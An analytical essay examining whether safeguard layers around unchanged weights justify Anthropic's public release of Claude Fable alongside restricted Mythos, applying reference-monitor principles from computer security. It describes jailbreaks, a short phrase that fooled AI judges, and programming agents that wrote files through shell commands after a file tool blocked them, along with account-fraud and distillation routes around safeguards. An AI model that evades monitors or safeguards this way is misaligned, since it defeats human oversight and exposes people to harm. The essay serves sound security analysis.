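# Can safeguards around unchanged model weights justify releasing an AI model more widely?

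## One model released in two forms

Since June 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has released its most powerful model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but Claude Mythos is restricted to vetted users, mostly life sciences researchers and organisations that defend software against attack. Both are the same trained model with different safeguards around it. Fable's safeguards stop people from using the model for certain kinds of work, such as breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic lifts some of them for Mythos users.

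The case for giving Fable to everyone therefore depends on the safeguards. Anthropic warned at the launch that, without them, criminals could use the model to do serious damage. It is hard to know how far to trust the safeguards, because the people they are meant to stop will try to get past them.

### Weights, refusals and the safeguard layer

A language model takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Its weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it transforms the input at every step. These numbers start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and programming this way, along with a good deal about how software breaks and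 how viruses work. After training, the weights stay fixed and determine what the model can do, so anyone who runs the same weights has the same model.

After that stage, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or otherwise. In a second stage, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. They also teach it to refuse by giving it harmful requests and rewarding it for declining them. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the weights along with everything else, including most of the knowledge needed for a harmful answer.

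The safeguard layer is everything the developer places around the weights while the model is running. Its main part is usually a classifier guard, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The layer also includes account rules and the monitoring of stored conversations. It doesn't change the weights, so a developer can tighten it for one customer and loosen it for another without retraining anything.

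Trained refusal and the safeguard layer protect against different kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report accompanying their release, describes a test that put harmful requests from 16 policy areas, in seven languages, to both versions. Mythos 5, running without the layer, responded harmlessly 97.09% of the time. Fable 5, with the layer on, did so 96.94% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Trained refusal therefore provided nearly all the protection against ordinary abuse. The layer matters in a few technical fields where the model on its own would often help.

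A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic uses the term for clever wording, but also for writing software that steers the model through a long task or setting several models to work together. Some jailbreaks unlock only a single task. A universal jailbreak is more worrying because it unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks with one technique, so the attacker does not have to start again at every step of an attack.

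### The releases of June to November 2026

Anthropic first restricted a model of this strength in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It said it hoped everyone could have such capabilities once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June Anthropic announced that the safeguards were ready. It released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners, both at the same price.

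The announcement named three areas in which the layer would step in:

- **Cybersecurity.** The guards cover the writing of exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into control over the machine, and also the rest of an intrusion, from scouting a target to moving through its network.
- **Biology and chemistry.** Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. Fable 5 blocked most of the field. Anthropic had come to worry about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and much of the relevant knowledge is dual use: the skill that helps design a virus shell for gene therapy could help design a harmful virus.
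- **Distillation.** This is the harvesting of a model's answers on a large scale in order to train a competing model, which its makers could then release with no safeguards at all.

The system card adds a fourth area, frontier AI development, where the safeguards target work such as building infrastructure for large training runs.

A blocked request usually still gets an answer. In Anthropic's apps, a fallback sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have turned on the fallback.

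Anthropic said the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. Most customers would rarely notice them, but a virologist or a security tester would have met them far more often. The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests got through. Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the safeguards to err on the side of blocking, which meant many false positives, or harmless requests that were blocked. It later explained in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that it had "intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could have the model sooner.

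The name "Mythos" is slightly misleading, since it suggests one product without safeguards. A restricted version is the same weights with some safeguards removed for a particular customer. The Glasswing partners got the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted and the cybersecurity ones in place. Both groups, like the public, had to accept that Anthropic would keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks.

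Both versions went offline later in June under US export controls and came back on 1 July with an additional classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". However, Anthropic changed what the safeguards block. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers because they often lack the source code. Anthropic also kept what it called a wider safety margin around the new model, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It also built Mythos 5.1 into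 Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code for flaws and suggests repairs, and that any customer on its Enterprise plan can use.

Version 5.2 came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again calls the two "the same underlying model", and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no difference between them in the new system card beyond the more permissive safeguards on Mythos. Organisations now apply for Mythos through two standing schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic maintains that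 the safeguards are as robust as before. We can't tell from the number of blocks whether this is true, because the number would fall if the safeguards had become either better at distinguishing harmless requests from harmful ones or more lax.

### What the layer holds back

The clearest measure of what is at stake is a test that Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The model receives 50 categories of crash that an older Claude model found in Firefox 147, caused by flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. It must turn one of those crashes into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which a web page's code should never be able to do. Anthropic runs five trials for each category, 250 in all, and gives full marks only for an exploit that works from start to finish.

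| Model | Who can use it | Trials ending in a full working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | vetted users | 98.0% |
| Mythos 5 | vetted users | 88.4% |
| Mythos Preview | vetted users | 70.8% |
| Opus 5 | the public | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | the public; also answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks | 8.8% |

The weights behind Fable 5 produced a working exploit in almost nine trials out of ten. Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when the safeguards block a request, did so in about one out of eleven. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 often gained some control over the processor but rarely completed the exploit. The company did not publish a separate score for Fable 5. Because the safeguards triggered consistently across all the cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on them. That conclusion holds for a user who asks plainly,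 since nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in the evaluations that Anthropic presented at the launch.

The test makes an attacker's job easier than it would be in practice. It supplies the crashes and leaves out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is also much narrower for other skills. When Anthropic asked the models to reproduce known flaws from a short description, Mythos 5 succeeded in 83.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. The weaker model is already good at finding flaws, so the layer mainly withholds the ability to turn them into working exploits.

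That step has become more valuable with each version. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the cybersecurity fallback for Fable 5.1 although Opus 5 was available. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Opus 4.8 in the same role for the newest version, while flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. Keeping the same fallback limits the public's access to exploit-writing, but it also let the gap between what a blocked user gets and what a successful jailbreaker gets grow from about 80 percentage points with Fable 5 to about 89 with Fable 5.1. Opus 5's score matters too, because the public can use that model behind safeguards that trigger less readily than Fable's, so an attacker who cannot jailbreak Fable can try Opus 5 instead.

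### Restricted versions at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gives one group of cyber defenders a model that shares its weights with the public one, and gives another group a separately trained model. In August 2026 it split Daybreak, its access programme for defenders, into two tiers. Many defenders were then meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The first tier, Daybreak Blue, follows the same pattern as Fable and Mythos. OpenAI's documentation page *Daybreak Blue* shows that the name points to GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* shows that the second tier uses a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that the company built this model on Sol and then trained it to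 find and exploit flaws better and to refuse less. This fine-tuning changed the weights, so the restricted model no longer has the same weights as the public one. OpenAI introduced a successor in November. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the new model as "trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities", which suggests separate training again. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. It is unclear whether OpenAI's restricted versions for biology, or Google's restricted versions in either field, share weights with the public models.

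OpenAI's tests on sensitive requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, show why the choice matters. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the public Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, Sol with its guardrails removed completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Removing the guardrails made little difference because Sol's trained refusals were still in place, and the large increase came only with new training. Mythos 5, by contrast, wrote the exploits with its outer layer off. The two companies used different tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, someone who defeats the layer around Fable has Mythos for that task, while Sol would still refuse most of OpenAI's test requests without its outer guardrails.

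### The argument for wider release

After the June suspension Anthropic stated its position in two sentences that look contradictory at first. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* it rated Mythos 5 above "all but the most skilled human security experts" at finding and exploiting flaws, and then wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". The weights are identical. Both statements can be true only if the safeguard layer counts as part of the product and does its job. Anthropic does not set the reasoning out step by step, but it needs six premises:

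1. **All public use passes through the layer.** A guard has no effect on a route that avoids it, whether the route is another product, a borrowed account or a stolen copy of the weights.
2. **The layer cannot be stripped off.** Customers adapt models to their own purposes, and none of the ways open to them may switch off the guards or train the refusals out.
3. **It recognises dangerous requests from determined adversaries.** Catching people who ask openly is the easy part. The guards also have to catch people who disguise their purpose, learn from each block and try again.
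4. **What it permits does not add up to what it blocks.** An attacker can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces, or combine Fable's permitted answers with help from another model.
5. **Breaches are noticed and repaired before serious harm.** Anthropic accepts that it can probably never rule out universal jailbreaks. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.
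6. **The remaining risk is worth the benefit, compared with the alternatives.** Anthropic could have kept the model for vetted users only, waited longer, or changed the weights themselves.

A classifier that misses some attacks may be tolerable if good monitoring lets the company spot the breach within hours. But monitoring cannot make up for a stolen copy of the weights, because a thief has no account that Anthropic could watch or close. The last premise needs a different kind of evidence. A jailbreak test can measure how hard the safeguard layer is to beat, but the harm from beating it depends on uplift, which is how much further the model takes an attacker than the tools already available. The benefit depends on what programmers and scientists do with Fable that they could not have done with Opus.

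The premises also differ in how anyone could know they are true. Security engineers use "assurance" to mean justified confidence that a safeguard will stop the people it is meant to stop. If nobody has broken a safeguard yet, it may be strong, or attackers may not have tried hard, and we can't tell which from its record so far.

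## The reference monitor: what computer security asks of a guard

The US Air Force faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share the same computers. Until then it had cleared every user of a machine for the most secret file on it, and guarded the machine and its users against outsiders. With wider sharing, a hostile person might have a legitimate account and permission to run programs. The Air Force asked a panel of experts how a computer could withstand such a person, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported their answer.

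Anthropic's public release has the same difficulty. Anyone can open an account and type whatever they like into Fable, so the safeguards have to work against people who already have access.

### Three requirements for a guard

The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a guard that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The guard compares each attempt with a table of rights that someone in authority has drawn up. A very small table might look like this:

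| User | Payroll file | Newsletter file |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | read, write | read |
| Ben | no access | read, write |

When Ben's program tries to read the payroll file, the guard looks up his row and the file's column, finds no right to read, and refuses. The decision doesn't depend on why Ben wants the file.

Anderson said such a guard must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

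Suppose the guard checks Ben's programs but not the backup program, which has to read everything. Ben can then get the backup program to copy the payroll file to a place where he can read it. Anderson accepted that some programs may need an exemption, but he argued that an exempt program becomes part of the security apparatus. Like the guard, it must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

The need for tamper-proofing is more obvious. If Ben can edit the table, he can give himself the right to read the payroll file, and the guard, working as designed, will let him read it.

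The guard must be small so that someone can verify that it works. A programming error might open the payroll file to anyone who asks for it in an unusual way. Ana has no reason to do that, so the error could go unnoticed through years of ordinary use. To rule out such errors, someone has to go through the whole guard and show that it gives the right answer in every case, which is impractical if the guard is large.

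Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, the HIS 635 computer with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. GCOS III itself did not qualify as the guard either. It ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis, and testers had broken into it several times, so it was not tamper-proof.

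Anderson was just as strict about evidence that a system was secure. Teams of testers had tried to break into various systems and, as far as the panel knew, had always succeeded. Anderson argued that even if a team failed, the system's security would be unknown, because the result depends so much on the testers' skill. Repairing the flaws they find doesn't show that the system is secure either, since nobody can tell whether they found them all.

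Anderson also thought that security added to a finished system had little chance of working. The safeguard layer is such an addition, since the model inside it can already write exploits. But part of the trouble in his day was that nobody could find every place in an operating system that needed a check. A model on a company's server returns its answers through channels the company controls, so it is much easier to tell where the check should go.

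### Five design principles

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for designing protection, five of which matter here. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible, so that people can inspect it line by line. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, including during startup, fault recovery and maintenance. It requires a foolproof way of identifying who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since. A guard that checked only the start of a conversation would have a similar flaw.

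The classifier guard most clearly departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults, under which a system refuses everything except what someone has explicitly permitted. Fable answers unless the guard recognises a danger. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred explicit permission because users soon complain when a design mistake makes a system refuse too much, while a mistake that makes it allow too much may go unnoticed in normal use. Anthropic came closer to a fail-safe default in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every request. It could hardly do the same for the whole product, because nobody can list everything a general assistant may be asked to do.

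Least privilege means giving each user and program only the rights needed for the job. Anthropic follows this principle when it lifts the biology safeguards for a biologist and leaves the cybersecurity ones in place. The public version fits the principle less easily because the same weights serve everyone. Most customers never need a working exploit, but the model they use is still able to write one, and the safeguards have to block that ability in every session.

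Under the principle of open design, protection should depend on keeping something small and replaceable secret, such as a password, rather than on hiding how the system works. Outsiders can then examine the design without weakening it. A classifier has no equivalent of a password, because what an attacker wants to know is which wordings it misses, and those depend on the whole classifier. The developer therefore has a reason to keep the classifier secret, but anyone with an account can learn about it by sending requests and seeing which ones it blocks.

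### What a guard can enforce by watching

Even a perfectly built guard can enforce only some rules. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out a precise limit for guards that watch a system step by step and stop it when the next step would break the rule. Such a guard has information only about what has happened so far, not about what the system will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

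Write $\sigma$ for a run of the system, meaning the sequence of its steps, which may be endless, and $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps. A guard of this kind can enforce a policy only if there is a test $\hat{P}$ on runs that meets three conditions:

1. The system obeys the policy exactly when each of its possible runs passes the test. If $\Pi$ is the set of those runs, the policy holds when $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ is true for every $\sigma$ in $\Pi$. Whether one run passes does not depend on the others.
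2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If a finite run $\tau$ fails, then $\tau$ followed by any further steps also fails: $\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$ for every $\sigma$.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If $\sigma$ fails, there is some $i$ for which $\sigma[..i]$ already fails: $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i\, \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$.

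Computer scientists call a policy that meets all three conditions a safety property, a much narrower use of "safety" than in "AI safety". One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The guard only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block any attempt to send. Anderson's table of rights also defines a safety property, because a violation is always a single forbidden access.

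Some reasonable rules fall outside the limit. A monitor can't enforce a rule against leaking secrets through a program's behaviour by watching a single run, because what an observer can infer depends on how the program would have behaved if the secret had been different. It also can't enforce a rule that everyone must eventually get a turn. However long someone has waited, their turn could still come next, so the monitor can never detect a violation.

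A rule can meet all three conditions and still be unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds. The violation happens at a definite moment, but the guard cannot stop time from passing.

### Looking up a right and judging a purpose

We can compare Ben's attempt to read the payroll file with a request to Fable for code that turns a browser crash into an exploit. Ben's request consists of a user, a file and a right. The table contains the answer, and anyone who doubts the guard can check its decisions against the table.

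The same request for exploit code could come from a programmer who wants to show that a flaw is serious, a tester hired by a bank, or a criminal. The right response depends on whether the target's owner has agreed. Anthropic has no table of who has agreed to what, so a classifier guard has to estimate the answer from the text.

Schneider's conditions make the difficulty more precise. Suppose the policy is that Fable must never help with an attack, and a run is the text of a conversation. The tester's run and the criminal's run are then identical, so any check that rejects one also rejects the other. We could instead count what people do afterwards as part of the run. The criminal's violation would then happen at a definite moment, during the break-in, but the guard could neither see nor prevent it, much like the guard that cannot stop the clock.

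The guard instead enforces the policy that Fable must not deliver an answer the classifier rates as dangerous. This policy meets the conditions, but the classifier's ratings are sometimes wrong. Schneider notes that a guard can replace a rule it cannot enforce with a stricter one, though this also stops some harmless runs, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. Fable 5's near-total block on biology was a step in that direction. An ordinary classifier lacks the protection of a stricter rule because it still misses some harmful requests, even though it blocks some harmless ones.

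In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, which are models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. His example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. An ordinary program can check exactly whether a payment would exceed a daily limit, or whether the user has withdrawn permission. Enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires judging whether a text contains personal data, and any system that does this will make mistakes.

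Ray then uses a standard result from statistics to show that those mistakes can be reduced only so far. For a single decision based on fixed information, each rate of missed violations sets a minimum rate of wrongly blocked requests. No combination of judges and surrounding software can do better with the same information. The trade-off was severe in one of his experiments, where a strict judge cut successful attacks on an agent from 4.7% to 0.4% of episodes but blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls.

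More information can improve the trade-off, and this seems to be the best argument for checking who is asking. If Anthropic knows that a request comes from a tester it has vetted, it can treat that request differently from an anonymous one with the same text.

### Scoring the safeguard layer

Some parts of the layer could meet Anderson's standard. The scores below are for each part's design, because an outsider cannot inspect how well Anthropic has built it.

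| Part | What it has to decide | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Small enough to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login and account permissions | Does this account have the right to use Mythos? | achievable | achievable | achievable |
| Tool permissions | May this session use this tool? | achievable if no other tool can do the same thing | achievable | achievable |
| Keeping the weights on the server | May this program read the weight files? | achievable | achievable | achievable for the check itself, hard for the servers around it |
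| Classifier guard | Does this text serve an attack? | achievable | partly | no |

For every part except the classifier guard, someone can decide in advance what to allow and write it down. Protecting the weights is the same task as protecting the payroll file. These checks can still fail in practice, and they guarantee less than they appear to. An account system can enforce its list of vetted users perfectly while the list contains the wrong person, because whether an applicant is an honest biologist can't be looked up the way a password can. Anderson left identifying users out of his concept, along with physical security and protecting communication lines.

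**Always invoked.** Users reach Fable through a server, so the operator can put the guard in their path, but this doesn't guarantee that every product and partner uses that path. With Mythos, Anthropic deliberately lifts parts of the guard for some customers. By Anderson's rule about exempt programs, each of those organisations, including its staff and accounts, becomes part of the security apparatus. Nobody can analyse a whole organisation as completely as Anderson wanted a guard to be analysed.

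A reference monitor must be **tamper-proof**. Users cannot edit a classifier that runs on someone else's server, but they write the text it reads. This isn't strictly tampering, because the classifier itself stays intact. But the result can be much the same as if Ben had edited the table, because the classifier bases its decision mostly on what the user wrote. The file monitor also reads a request that Ben writes, but he gains no new rights by phrasing it cleverly.

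**Small enough to verify.** A classifier is usually a neural network, and nobody can establish from its weights how it will treat every possible text. Anderson's method also requires a precise model of what the system must do, so that the finished system can be shown to match it. For file access, the table of rights is central to that model. Nobody has an equally exact definition of text that serves an attack.

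Shrinking the classifier would serve economy of mechanism, but it would not supply the missing definition and would probably make the classifier's judgements worse. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes how filters have to decide quickly and with little compute, while the model they guard can reason at length.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a related result. For some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it establishes only that such models exist, and Fable need not be one of them. A detector that reads the model's internal activity also has access to more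 information than the outside filters that Ball and colleagues consider.

### Reference monitors for AI agents

Several research groups have recently built or proposed reference monitors for AI agents. These control actions, such as changing a file or sending a network request, but not the content of ordinary answers.

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) run an agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with a few fixed connections to the outside. Every file change and network request has to pass through those connections, whether it comes from a built-in tool or a script the agent has just written. The monitor therefore needs no information about how the agent works.

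Hempel and colleagues separate confinement from authorisation, two tasks that people tend to conflate when they speak of a "guard". Confinement means that nothing leaves the machine until the monitor releases it. They guarantee this even for a completely hostile agent, provided that the monitor and its host computer are sound and the agent has no other channel to the outside. Authorisation means deciding what to release. They offer no guarantee for this, because it depends on what the user wanted. Written rules about trusted sources settle most cases, and a language model or a human decides the rest.

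The first step of an attack often looks like ordinary work, so the monitor can hold back a doubtful action, let the agent continue on a private copy of the files, and decide when it has more evidence. Hempel and colleagues tried this on AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, against 82.7% without protection. A stricter setting, which refused everything that the written rules could not approve, stopped attacks about equally well, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. The fallible judge was worth including because it made the system usable, and the exact rules limited its power.

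Little of this applies to Fable's guard. Hempel and colleagues mainly treat the user as trustworthy and the attacker as a third party, whereas a Fable user may be the attacker. They also explicitly exclude harm done solely through the text of an agent's response. Delaying a file change helps because nobody outside has to see the change yet. Delaying an answer helps less, because the missing evidence is often what the user will do with it, and that comes only after the user has read it.

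*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete "only if the agent has no other way to act". *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) allows for a malicious user and checks each tool call before it runs, but it assumes that the attacker cannot bypass the monitor. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes how cloud systems can prevent such a bypass by rejecting any command to change them that lacks the broker's own credentials.

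Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found such routes in programming agents that people already use. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, but the agent could still write there with an operating system command. In all five trials with a real model, the agent wrote the file that way, four times after the file tool had blocked it.

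Li and colleagues also looked at two permission monitors that are themselves language models. When the researchers made the monitor's model fail, for instance by returning an error or no reply, the monitors blocked the action in all ten cases, as fail-safe defaults require. However, both monitors read text that the agent had written, and one kept its verdict in a file that the agent could change. The researchers did not try to fool the monitors. Ray tested something similar on 11 other AI judges by adding the same short phrase to each text they assessed. For eight of them, the share of violations they missed clearly rose, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The judges were given only brief instructions without context, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a deployed guard, but Fable's guard shares the weakness.

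Even a monitor that cannot be bypassed needs a policy. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the reference-monitor concept specifies where the guard must stand and how to protect it, but not what it should forbid. Someone can often write down what to forbid for payments or file changes, but a written policy for requests about viruses or software flaws soon depends on words such as "harmful" that take judgment to apply.

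### Is the standard too strict?

Spam filters and card-fraud detectors would also fail Anderson's test, because they infer intent from imperfect signs and are too complex to verify completely. People are still right to use them. Saltzer and Schroeder would not have objected, since they wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and serve best as warnings. In their view, designers who find a violation should look for trouble and either deal with it or show that it is unimportant. So the layer may be well worth having even though its classifier cannot pass Anderson's test.

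The comparison is less reassuring when the guard fails, because a single failure can do more harm. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds, and a bank can often refund a fraudulent payment. These losses add up fairly steadily, so it makes sense to judge the filter by its average accuracy. But one working exploit for a popular program could harm a great many people, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak could use it again for the next task. Developers also get worse feedback about these failures. People report spam and dispute payments they didn't make, but the victim of a break-in usually can't tell which model helped write the exploit.

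Saltzer and Schroeder also discuss judging a safeguard by its work factor, which compares the effort needed to get past it with the attacker's resources. A password of four letters has 26<sup>4</sup> = 456,976 possibilities. That may be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second will find it in under half a second. Anthropic's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and costly follows the same reasoning.

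They doubted that this method would often work for computers. We can count possible passwords, but it is very hard to estimate how long an attacker will take to find a mistake in the design. Looking for a jailbreak is a search of this second kind. Failed attempts by good testers are still better evidence than Anderson's verdict of "unknown" suggests, because they show that people with similar skill and time may fail too. But the estimate can quickly become outdated if attackers automate the search, as it does for passwords.

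A reliable record of break-ins can also substitute for a perfect lock. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers but will damage the cabinet, so an army that kept its battle plan there would know to make a new one. They thought this approach rarely suited computers, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. It suits Anthropic better, since Anthropic keeps the traffic on its own side for 30 days. But a person or another classifier still has to recognise the jailbreak in those records, and by then the attacker may have an exploit that Anthropic can't take back by closing the account.

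The comparison with spam filters also justifies a looser standard only for the part of the layer that has to judge meaning. Nobody would accept a bank that let some payments skip its fraud checks by accident, or let customers edit their own balances. Engineers can exactly specify account permissions, access to the weights and the path each request takes to the model, so it is reasonable to hold these parts to the stricter standard.

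## Access to the model that does not pass through the public safeguards

The first of the six premises is that all public use of the model passes through the safeguard layer. This is easy to arrange when someone uses Fable in a browser, but the same weights also run behind other products and for other customers. Complete mediation requires each of these routes to have its own safeguards.

| Route to the weights | Who can use it | What guards it |
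|---|---|---|
| Fable through Anthropic's apps or programming interface | anyone with an account | the full safeguard layer |
| Fable through a cloud company or another firm's software | that company's customers | the classifiers and 30-day storage, with less knowledge of who is asking |
| Mythos | vetted organisations and researchers | vetting, account security, storage, and any safeguards left on |
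| Claude Security | any Enterprise customer | the limits of the product |
| Test and internal versions | staff, outside evaluators, some contractors | isolated test systems, staff rules, monitoring |
| A stolen copy of the weights | the thief | nothing, once the copy is out |

### False and stolen accounts

Anthropic does not allow the use of Claude in China, but access is easy to buy there. In one ordinary Beijing office building, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell it, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that resellers open thousands of accounts under false names, pay with fake or stolen credit cards, and use API keys (secret codes that identify a customer's software) stolen from real companies. Resellers also exploit corporate discounts and split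 single subscriptions among dozens of users, according to Tom's Hardware. When Anthropic began asking some users for photo ID and a live selfie, the resellers' suppliers recruited people in poorer countries to pass the checks.

The trade is large. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported in February that three Chinese AI companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone between May and July. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

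Criminals also use other people's accounts. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, used one stolen company key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reported that Anthropic started locking users out in August because malware on their computers had stolen their login sessions.

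A false account doesn't switch off the classifier guard, though, so someone who buys resold access to Fable faces the same blocks as everyone else. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Anthropic observed Zhipu employees switching to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is weaker evidence, since Fable was available for less than three of those nine months and Anthropic can only count the misuse it detects.

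False accounts defeat the part of the safeguards that depends on knowing who the user is. In May Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days. Another account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anyone monitoring it for a suspicious pattern would have seen several people's work mixed together, and if it had been banned, each customer would only have had to switch suppliers.

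This matters most in biology. Anthropic concluded from several cases of dual-use research that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent, and that safe access also requires evidence about the account and the institution behind it. Resellers earn money by faking or hiding that evidence.

This can also happen at cloud companies. Fortune (2026) reported that one network of fake accounts spread its requests across different API keys and cloud providers. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes a seller that claimed to get cheap access from the free credit Amazon gives new customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models. The seller advertised several Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable.

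Some business customers had also negotiated agreements that nobody would store their conversations, and the virology platform used a service of this kind to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic closed that gap for its strongest models with the 30-day storage rule, which overrides such agreements on other companies' platforms as well as Anthropic's own, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Forrester also points out that any software supplier can build Fable into its products. The classifiers still check those requests, but Anthropic's customer is the supplier, and Anthropic may know nothing about the person typing.

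In distillation, a competitor collects a model's answers through the safeguards and uses them to train another model, which those safeguards don't cover. According to Anthropic's research, a model trained on Claude's answers can help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when those answers contain little about either. The competitor gets an imitation, not the original weights, so the risk depends on how good the imitation is.

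### Vetted users and their contractors

With Mythos, the account determines which safeguards are off, so a borrowed login is worth much more. There is no confirmed case of anyone reselling Mythos access, but outsiders got into its predecessor.

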